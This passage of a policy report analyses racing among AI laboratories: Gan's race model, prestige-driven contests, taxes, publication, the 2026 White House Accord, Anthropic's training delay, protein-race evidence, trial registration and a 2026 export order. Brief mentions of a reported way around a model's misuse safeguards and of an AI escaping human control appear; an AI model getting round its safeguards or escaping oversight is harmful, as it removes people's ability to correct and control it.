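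The effect of removing the contest also depends on what else has changed. If Gan removes the contest first, the gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks by 91 percent, but if the laboratories already count all the danger they add, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of it. The average of the two is 65 percent. The order matters because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

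The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month. Removing the contest then closes 69 percent of the gap if it is the first change made and 20 percent if it is the second, or 44 percent on average. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, the contest isn't needed to explain the assumed pace.

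The calculation also depends on other assumptions. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ leads the laboratories to spend exactly half their computing power on research. If safety research doesn't make later systems any safer, delay only prolongs the danger, and even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. The model also holds each laboratory's pace constant, so none can speed up after seeing a rival pull ahead.

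### Taxing a prize that is partly prestige

Gan's prize is purely commercial. The figures in the next table are this report's own calculations from Gan's formula, with κ held at 0.075. They compare that prize with one of equal total value that is one third money and two thirds prestige. A catastrophe would destroy the prestige as well as the money.

| Tax | Hurdle if the prize is all money | Hurdle if two thirds is prestige |
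|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Half the prize money | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| All the prize money | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| Half the prize money and half of every laboratory's other business | 8.3% | 10.1% |

Taxing half of a purely commercial prize reduces Π from 3*B* to 1.5*B*. The prize's share of the total falls from a half to a third, and the hurdle falls to about 5.8 percent. If 2*B* of the prize is prestige, the same tax takes 0.5*B*, and the hurdle falls only to about 7.6 percent. Even taking all the prize money would then reduce Π by less than the 50 percent tax on a purely commercial prize.

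In Gan's results for other cases, a hurdle of 5.0 percent goes with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, and a hurdle of 6.8 percent with a 66 percent chance. As a rough estimate, then, the tax would reduce the chance from 75 percent to between 53 and 66 percent if the prize were all money, but would leave it above 66 percent if most of the prize were prestige.

The last row of the table may be the most important for policy, because it resembles an ordinary tax on profits. If only money is at stake, taxing winners and losers at the same rate doesn't affect the race, because it reduces the payoffs from winning and losing in the same proportion. If prestige is also at stake, the tax makes the race faster, because it reduces what a laboratory would earn without winning but not the prestige of winning.

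### Would publishing everything stop the race?

Gan finds one way to slow the laboratories to the common rule's pace without imposing the rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately and completely, none could get ahead, so speed wouldn't help anyone win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so each laboratory would have to weigh the full effect of its research on the danger against the full effect on the timing.

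Real publication is less complete than in Gan's model. A company that delays publishing its findings has a head start until it does, and it can keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. And because it defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, it excludes harm from criminals who might use a published AI model.

This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous. Gan's laboratories share the capability itself, whereas knowing how capable a rival is doesn't give a team that rival's capability. The difference could matter a great deal if publication were only partial. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. If publication made two rivals equally capable but either could still get ahead by skimping on safety, the lead, and therefore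 the safety level, would be zero.

Publishing a finding removes the commercial advantage of having it, but it is also how scientists establish that they were first. Full publication could therefore end the race for money without ending the race for credit. Academic scientists still race to be first, even though their research is fairly open.

### Slowing down the careless

Bova and colleagues mention another family of models, by the computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors, in which companies copy competitors who are doing well instead of calculating the best strategy. In each round of development, a company either takes precautions or skips them, which is faster but risks losing everything.

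In a simplified race, two teams compete for a prize worth 1. Skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, so it can earn 1.5 times as much in the same period, but it also gives the team a 50 percent chance of failing. If a careless team fails against a careful one, nobody gets the prize. Two careful teams expect 0.5 each and two careless ones expect 0.375 each, so both would prefer that everyone be careful. But a careless team facing a careful one expects 0.75, and the careful one gets nothing. If a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, it earns 0.56 on average by being careless and 0.25 by being careful. Other teams notice this and become careless too.

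In this version, the conflict arises when the chance of failure is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, careless teams fail so often that more teams become careful without any intervention. Below it, teams do better on average when they all go fast.

In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), Han and co-authors studied sanctions that slow down careless teams and rewards that speed up careful ones. Both directly affect who comes first. They found that sanctions can make a race safer but can also hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. In several scenarios, rewards achieved safety without holding back such innovation.

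Incentives that change speed suit developers who want prestige, because they work the same way whatever the prize is. In the example, if a sanction made a careless team slower than its careful rival, the careless team would lose. A fine, by contrast, would have to exceed 0.31 of the prize to make care the better choice. If the prize came with prestige worth three times the money, the fine would have to exceed 1.25 times the prize money, which is more than twice what a careless team earns in money on average.

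Speeding up careful teams may be riskier than this suggests, because their rivals may cut safety work to keep up, as they do in Jensen and colleagues' model.

### Contests for rank

Economists have also studied contests in which status is the whole prize. In *Contests for Status* (2007), Moldovanu, Sela and Shi consider an employer who sorts people into ranks according to their output. Each person's status is the number of people in lower ranks minus the number in higher ones, so the total is always zero. For example, three laboratories in three separate ranks would have statuses of 2, 0 and −2.

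The employer can't create more status but can decide where the ranks begin and end. Moldovanu and colleagues find that an employer who wants as much effort as possible should always put exactly one person in the top rank. Someone who wants AI laboratories to hurry less could instead put more than one laboratory there. If two of the three shared the top rank, the three laboratories would have status of 1, 1 and −2. Coming first would then bring no more status than coming second, although all three would still compete to avoid coming last. If all three shared one rank, they would have no status to compete for.

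This is more promising than the windfall clause. A winner can't hand over half of the prestige after the race, but people can decide beforehand how much to admire a laboratory for coming first. But while an employer controls job titles, no single authority controls which AI laboratory the public, the press and other researchers consider the best.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised four layers of safety controls:

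- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord is voluntary and includes no penalties, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start."

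The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so in Gan's model the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent a month. The audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety work. But if all three laboratories raised their safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, they would also race faster, spending 75 percent on capability research instead of 50. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

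That would still be a large reduction for a voluntary agreement, if the companies did that much more safety work. But the accord doesn't require them to, and Gan's model doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

The accord also makes little use of prestige. All six companies got the same credit for signing, so a signature doesn't distinguish a careful company from a careless one. The companies don't have to publish their audit results either, so outsiders can't admire the one with the best results.

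### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, will start in January instead of November.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation for the pause at length. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. It wanted at least six weeks, mainly to better protect its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because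 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will have much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), it estimates that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, though it suspects that this is slightly too low. Much of the progress toward a more capable model continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research doesn't stop.

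The two views can both be right, because Amodei was comparing the delay with the gap between competitors and the AI Futures Project was estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. But they imply different things about what Anthropic gave up. In Gan's model, if three laboratories are level and one of them arrives six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to 31 percent. A delay of two or three days hardly changes its chance. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice its place in the race for safety, but better evidence that it will accept some loss and inconvenience when no law requires it.

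Gan's results also suggest that one company can't do much alone. If one of the three laboratories slowed to the common rule's pace, the other two would cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

Amodei is more optimistic about what one company can do, and his view depends largely on reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented people and competitors copy those practices to keep up. When new recruits say they came because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have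 done this.

This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, so it needs independent support. But it is consistent with the theory of status contests. Laboratories that compete to be known as the most careful are still competing for rank, and one can rise only if another falls, but their effort goes into safety. Gan's model leaves out this kind of competition because its laboratories can win only by arriving early.

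Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that trying to stay in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also rejects a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China.

They agree more about waiting periods. Amodei proposes a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic, on its own, is trying a 14-day version. If it kept doing this throughout the takeoff period, the delays would be about two and four weeks respectively, much longer than the delay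 from postponing one training run.

An ambitious director should also find a waiting period for everyone easier to accept than a voluntary delay, because it doesn't let a rival go ahead. But the director would have a strong reason to cheat, since even a small secret advance could be enough to come first while everyone else waits.

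## Do people who race for credit cut corners?

In the race models, people give up some safety to try to be first. Evidence from academic science can test this assumption, because scientists race mainly for credit, and in one field they leave detailed records of how carefully they worked.

### The priority rule

Under science's priority rule, credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. The sociologist Robert Merton, who described the rule in 1957, wrote that a scientist's only property right in a discovery is other people's recognition that the scientist made it. He later collected 264 cases in which more than one person made the same discovery.

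*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) repeats a practical explanation for the rule, which is that a team that publishes second can't prove it would have finished without reading the first team's paper. The rule also encourages scientists to work hard and publish quickly. But Charles Darwin complained that naming each species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work."

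Protein structures are a good test of Darwin's complaint because scientists can rarely patent them, so the immediate prize for winning a race is credit rather than a product to sell. Credit still leads to money indirectly, and some scientists may want it for that reason. Kellogg Insight (2025) quotes Hill describing academic recognition as "credit that I can turn into salary from a university."

### Rushed proteins

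A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which drug designers often need to know. To find it, a scientist usually grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystal and the model tends to produce a better structure. Scientists then upload the structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

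Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to measure three things:

- **Quality** combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to data that the scientist set aside for checking, and the number of implausible angles in the model.
- **Speed** is the time between collecting the X-ray data and uploading the structure.
- **Competition** is whether a second team had already uploaded the same or a very similar protein when the first team's structure became public.

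Scientists can't see each other's progress, so they respond to suspected rivals as well as actual ones. Hill and Stein therefore also used facts known beforehand to estimate each protein's potential, meaning how often other scientists were likely to cite its structure. They expected proteins with high potential to attract more rivals.

Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential had about a 10 percent chance of a race, compared with about 6 percent for those at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years. The quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, which means the average one was worse than roughly three-quarters of the low-potential structures.

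Allowing for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the gap probably isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to work on. When Hill and Stein compared structures from the same laboratory head, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, so the gap doesn't seem to arise just because careless scientists prefer famous proteins.

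The most persuasive comparison is with structural genomics groups, which governments funded to map many kinds of protein. These groups had little interest in winning races, and only 19 percent of their structures appeared in a journal article, against 83 percent for other scientists. Both did work of similar quality on low-potential proteins, but the other scientists' quality fell much more on high-potential ones. Using the genomics groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition led scientists to complete high-potential structures more than four months faster than low-potential ones, and at a quality 0.4 standard deviations lower.

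They consider this estimate conservative, because the genomics groups may have cared a little about credit too. People who care less about credit may also have chosen to work there, so the comparison doesn't prove that a different employer would make an ambitious scientist more careful. Quick work also isn't always careless. The genomics groups finished about a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom wrote papers, but they spent more time on important proteins, whereas other scientists spent less time on them.

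One result fits the theory less well. Structures that were actually raced took about five months less than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein attribute this to their measure of competition, since a scientist may rush for fear of a rival who never appears. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more races because of their medical uses, with proteins from other organisms. The human proteins took about two months less and were 0.2 standard deviations worse in quality. This comparison supports the theory only if human proteins don't have lower quality for some other reason.

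Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. When scientists thought a project was very competitive, they said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Random assignment makes this good evidence that perceived competition changed their answers, but the experiment didn't measure what they do in practice.

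The lost quality matters in practice, since about 35 percent of the structures from scientists outside the genomics groups were too blurred for designing drugs, by one common standard. Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

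### What second place is worth

In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein studied 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team was scooped, meaning that it had already uploaded its structure when the winner's became public. In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but uploaded its structure a week after Irvine did. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations over five years, compared with 39 for Leiden's paper in a less prominent journal.

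On average, scooped projects were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published. They were about 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21 percent fewer citations. The winner therefore got 56 percent of the two papers' citations, which is far from winner-take-all. Winning teams came from slightly stronger universities, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the results.

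The loser's penalty depended on the delay. Papers that came out within a month of each other got similar numbers of citations, while a loser who was eight months late got about half as many as the winner. Reputation could matter more than priority. A well-known laboratory got 65 percent of the citations when it beat a little-known one, but a little-known laboratory got 46 percent when it won.

Scooped scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations for their other work over the next five years. The drop was 34 percent for newcomers and 16 percent for veterans, and newcomers were also about 12 percent less likely to publish anything in the life sciences. After ten years the effects were smaller and could not be measured well. A young scientist can therefore have good reason to fear losing, even though second place earns considerable credit.

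But most scientists seem to fear it too much. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project. The table compares their average answers with the actual outcomes in the archive, both overall and in the races most like the imagined scenario.

| | All projects or races | Most similar races | Scientists' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 3% | 8% | 27% |
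| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 85% | 98% | 67% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 21% | 14% | 59% |

Only 9 percent of the scientists invited took part, and those most worried about being scooped may have been the most likely to answer. Respondents may also have been thinking of kinds of overlap that the archive doesn't record. Citations don't capture every reward, such as a job that goes to only one candidate. Still, the gaps are large, and even these pessimistic scientists expected the loser to get 29 percent of the citations.

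Scientists who overestimate the chance of being scooped, or how much credit they would lose, can rush more than the real stakes justify. Suppose another month of checking would make a paper 2 percent more valuable but raise the chance of being scooped from 10 to 15 percent. If a scooped scientist loses 21 percent of the credit, the added risk reduces expected credit by 1.1 percent. That is less than the 2 percent gain, so the checks are worthwhile. A scientist who thinks the loss would be 59 percent expects a 3.1 percent reduction and skips the checks. If the scientist also thinks that being scooped is three times as likely as it really is, the expected reduction rises to 10.8 percent.

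Hill and Stein hope that publishing the true figures will calm people down. A team that learns second place is worth more than it thought has a reason to slow down. The information that made races more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model was of a different kind, since learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to hurry.

### Racing a stranger for two pounds

An experiment published in July 2026 gave people a direct choice between safety and danger, which the protein scientists did not have. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and told them to act as companies racing for "technological supremacy."

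In each round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. If both chose safe, each earned 1 unit of money, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied.

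Only players who won or tied for first could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The next table works out what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race under these rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
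|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players did much better if both stayed safe throughout. But one unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who was always safe, and when the maximum risk was 90 percent, that one round carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

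From the second round on, the 98 participants at the lowest risk chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. The 105 at the middle risk (60 percent) and the 138 at the highest (90 percent) each chose it 56 percent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at the highest risk than at the middle one, but they found no difference. A winner who chose unsafe development in 56 percent of rounds had about a 34 percent chance of losing everything at the middle risk and a 50 percent chance at the highest.

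People in the lowest-risk group did choose the unsafe option more often, but Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the middle-risk group and 43 percent of the highest-risk group. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other personal traits.

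The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe roughly doubled if their rival had just done so. However, some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, and the effect was smaller and only borderline significant in an analysis that allowed for this.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. The increase was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. When the player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, being further behind slightly lowered those odds. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

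The experiment can't show whether people cut corners for prestige, because the players were anonymous and raced for money. Some may have enjoyed winning for its own sake, but their choices would look the same as those of players who wanted the £2. A more direct test would offer some pairs a public ranking instead of cash.

The results are relevant to financial penalties because the setback worked much like a fine that fell only on the winner. Raising the maximum risk by half had no visible effect on people racing for money. But an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, so the experiment doesn't show how willing people are to put others at risk.

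### From proteins to AI companies

The protein studies are better evidence about prestige, but a poor protein structure harms few people, and another team can replace it. An AI disaster could harm millions and be impossible to undo, so AI developers might take more care, especially if they would suffer too. But biologists have agreed on how to measure a structure's quality, and anyone can look up the results. Outsiders find it much harder to tell how safe a frontier model is, so a developer who skips tests risks less embarrassment.

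AI developers also race for money. According to Jotwell, a site where law professors review new scholarship, some scholars have similar worries about patents, which reward inventors for filing first and may discourage them from refining the invention. A company that expects both revenue and fame from being first has more reason to hurry than a biologist who expects only credit. But its customers may also pay for reliability, so we can't infer from the protein results how large the overall effect would be.

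The protein races suggest that a developer might lose little credit from a short delay. Losers who published within a month of the winner received about as many citations. Anthropic's six-week training delay is only slightly longer. But the public may remember which company first built AGI much more clearly than biologists remember who first solved a protein's structure.

Developers' beliefs about the prize may matter more than its true size. Biologists overestimated how much losing a race would hurt them, even though there had been more than a thousand races in their field. Nobody has yet won the race to AGI, so AI developers have no results to check their beliefs against. Some have also expected the winner to gain enormous power, as Brockman and Sutskever did when they warned Musk about an "AGI dictatorship."

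Gan's race model gives a rough idea of how much such beliefs could matter. The model's value for a head start is what laboratories would have to believe it is worth to race as fast as Gan assumed. If laboratories overestimated that value by as much as biologists overestimated the citations they would lose, correcting the mistake would lower the threshold for accepting another month of delay from 8.3 to about 3.4 percent.

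Being first hasn't been decisive in AI so far. OpenAI made chatbots famous with ChatGPT, but on its first day of trading in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about twice what OpenAI had been worth in May. That might reassure a director who is racing for market share. But a director who expects the first AGI to put all its rivals out of the race would say that chatbots are a poor guide to what comes next.

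## Can control of credit, access and permission work where money does not?

Public disapproval and government restrictions can both affect a laboratory director who doesn't care about money. Nobody yet knows how much credit or power the first AGI will bring, but other people control part of that reward because they can refuse to admire a laboratory that cut corners. A government can also stop the laboratory from competing.

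In the race between careful and careless teams, withholding prestige can make it better to be careful even when taking away the prize money would not. A careless team is 1.5 times as fast but fails half the time. Suppose first place brings 1 in money and 3 in prestige, and a team is equally likely to meet either kind of rival. The team then expects 2.25 from being careless and 1 from being careful. Taking all the prize money from careless winners would reduce the 2.25 to 1.69, so being careless would still be better. Letting them keep the money but giving them no prestige would reduce it to 0.56, so being careful would be better. Withholding three-quarters of the prestige would be enough.

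For this to work, someone has to control that much of the prestige and be able to tell who was careless.

### How medical editors got trials registered

Medical journals have had this kind of control. Companies and academics who test a treatment can publish only the trials that went well, which makes the treatment look better than it is. A public register lists each trial before anyone knows the result, so outsiders can notice if the result is never published. A 1997 American law required companies to register trials of drugs for serious diseases, but it set no penalty, and many companies ignored it.

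In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include the editors of the Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that its members' journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. Trials that began on or after July 1, 2005, had to register before enrolling patients, and older ones had until September 13. *The ICMJE and URM* explains that the register had to be free to search and belong to a nonprofit body. Only ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine, qualified at the time.

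Drug companies and researchers resisted registration at first because they feared it would be a burden and stifle competition. But the response soon became "overwhelming", according to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008). Deborah Zarin and co-authors at the National Library of Medicine counted 13,153 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73 percent.

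Part of this jump was a backlog of trials already running. One Japanese register also had a peak around September 2005, but *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* found that new registrations then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. From April 2007, researchers had to register their trials before applying for certain government health grants, but monthly registrations didn't begin to climb until June 2008.

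The journals' rule also had gaps. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28 percent of the trials in ten leading journals were unregistered. Another study found no registration for 39 percent of the trials it sampled from MEDLINE, a large database of medical papers. Some companies registered trials without revealing much about them. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* recounts that the editors had warned they would treat entries with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate. But Zarin and co-authors found that the main outcome field was blank for 24 percent of the industry trials they saw registered between May and October 2005.

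Still, the editors made registration normal in medicine without fining anyone. Researchers couldn't easily get the same credit elsewhere, and an editor could check a registration number in a minute. But this is only partly evidence about prestige, because a paper in a leading journal also helps a company sell its drug.

### A law with fines that nobody paid

In 2007 Congress passed a stronger law that required sponsors of most drug and device trials to register them, and many to post their results within a year of finishing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine a sponsor up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor didn't fix the problem within 30 days of a formal notice. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe more than $3 million.

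Compliance was poor. Monique Anderson and co-authors studied trials that ended between 2008 and 2012, and found in 2015 that only 13 percent had posted results within a year of ending. New regulations clarified the duty in 2017. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre then found in 2020 that, of 4,209 trials due to report, 41 percent had reported on time and 64 percent had reported at all. By then the FDA had not fined anyone. It sent its first formal notice in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

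This comparison doesn't prove that credit works better than fines, because registering a trial takes much less work than analyzing and posting its results, and results can be embarrassing. The FDA also never imposed the fine, so the comparison shows little about how well fines work when they are imposed. The FDA had sent some sponsors preliminary warnings before 2021, and most of those sponsors then posted their results.

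The editors' main advantage may have been that they could refuse a paper with almost no effort or loss. A leading journal has plenty of other papers to publish, while an agency that imposes a fine has to gather evidence and may have to defend its decision in court.

### The gene-edited twins

Withholding credit works less well on someone who expects to become famous anyway. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to keep a father from infecting his children. Most scientists in the field thought it was far too early to try this in people, and Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade it but set no clear penalty.

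He told some foreign scientists about his plans, and several advised against them, but none stopped him. Chinese investigators later concluded that he had evaded oversight, used a forged ethics approval, and acted for personal fame and profit. He also owned shares in gene-sequencing companies, so prestige may not have been his only motive.

The registration rule didn't stop him either. He added the trial to China's register only in November 2018, long after the experiment had begun. He then announced the twins in online videos and at a conference in Hong Kong, without waiting for a journal to accept his paper. Journals' power to refuse the work didn't keep him from becoming one of the best-known scientists in the world.

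His colleagues condemned him almost unanimously, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. He left prison in 2022 and resumed gene-editing research.

The punishment may have deterred others. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov also wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and there is no public sign that he went ahead. We can't tell from one case whether he was deterred by the ministry, by He Jiankui's punishment, or by the lack of prestige in coming second.

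He Jiankui's case suggests that people who want prestige are easier to police than people who want power, because they have to reveal what they did to get credit for it, so the authorities will eventually find out. But by then, the gene-edited twins had already been born. An AI system that had escaped human control would be harder to deal with than a scientist who had made his work public.

### Who could withhold credit from an AI company?

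AI companies have a problem with selective reporting much like the one the medical editors faced. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one safety test by luck, and its developer runs ten different tests. The developer then has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one pass it can publish. If it had to register all ten tests beforehand, readers would also see the failures.

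An AI conference could refuse papers from any laboratory that didn't register its safety tests and large training runs. But researchers in industry publish relatively little, and companies usually announce their most important models on their own websites. The rule would have the greatest effect on the most open laboratories, and could give them a reason to publish less.

Excluding careless laboratories from leading conferences might influence individual researchers who, like the biologists in Stern's survey, value permission to publish. Those laboratories might then have to pay more to attract researchers who want a scientific reputation, though they can probably afford to.

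Organizations that test and rank AI models may have more influence over the companies themselves. They could refuse to rank a model until its developer had registered its safety tests and published the results. A developer that refused would lose a convenient way to prove that its new model is the best. The rule would work only if the main testers adopted it together, as the medical editors did, because otherwise a company could take its model to a less demanding tester. Even then, a model that proved a famous theorem would make news without a ranking.

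Funders and professional bodies could impose similar conditions. But leading AI companies don't depend on research grants, and AI engineers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence to work. A government could require one for people who run the most dangerous experiments. They would then need to keep their professional standing to do this work, and anyone who lost the licence couldn't take the same job at a competitor.

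### Limits that ignore motives

A government that limits what developers may do doesn't have to know what they want. Suppose it wants the leading team in Naudé and Dimitri's race to invest no more than 0.1 in research. If the team wants only profit, a tax that makes research 50 percent more expensive is enough. If the team also values prestige at three times the money, it would still invest 0.3 under that tax, and the government would have to make research six times as expensive to bring it down to 0.1. A tax that high would drive a team that wants only profit out of the race. A cap of 0.1 works for both kinds of team, provided the government can enforce it.

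In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared prices and limits as ways to regulate any activity. When an authority doesn't know how much a restriction will cost firms, a limit is better if harm rises steeply as the activity increases. A price is better if harm rises slowly, because a limit could then impose large costs for little benefit. An authority can't see how much AI developers value prestige, so it can't know how much they would lose under a restriction. Weitzman's argument therefore favors limits if a little more AI research could make a catastrophe much more likely.

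Computing power is a natural target for a cap, since a large training run needs thousands of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to do more with each chip, so the government would have to keep lowering the cap. Like a tax on electricity, the cap would also affect harmless work unless the government could tell which uses were harmless.

### Nineteen days without Fable

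In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could take an AI model off the market. On June 2 it announced, in an executive order, a voluntary process for developers to share new models with it up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic about two models the company had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before any foreign national could use them, including its own employees in the United States.

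According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company turned off both models for everyone because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse. It said the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

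A second letter on June 26 exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic planned to make Fable available again worldwide the next day, the German broadcaster DW reported.

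The order stopped a commercial product within hours, which no tax or lawsuit could have done. It may also have influenced other developers. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't use the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026).

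But the episode isn't a good test of whether permission works on people who want prestige. Anthropic had already released both models, so it had the credit for building them. It lost revenue and annoyed its customers, which would matter to a company that wanted only profit. The order probably frustrated the curiosity of Anthropic's foreign researchers, who lost access for two weeks to models that some of them had presumably helped build, while their American colleagues could continue.

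Refusing a developer permission to release a model might not reduce its prestige much either, because the company could still announce the model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The company might even get more attention because the government considered the model so powerful. A permit would affect the race for credit more if developers needed it before training.

### Permission as a political weapon

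The power to switch off one company's product is also easy to abuse. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented and reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over safeguards on military uses of its models. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes its researcher Adam Thierer, who thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic."

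The evidence of a political motive is circumstantial. Kessler testified that the order followed the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed it, because the law didn't require them to for this type of letter. Unless the government publishes its evaluation, outsiders can't judge whether it treated Anthropic fairly.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown points out that the order treated remote use of a model as an export, although the bureau had concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A developer tempted to cut corners may take such a power less seriously if it expects a court to strike it down.

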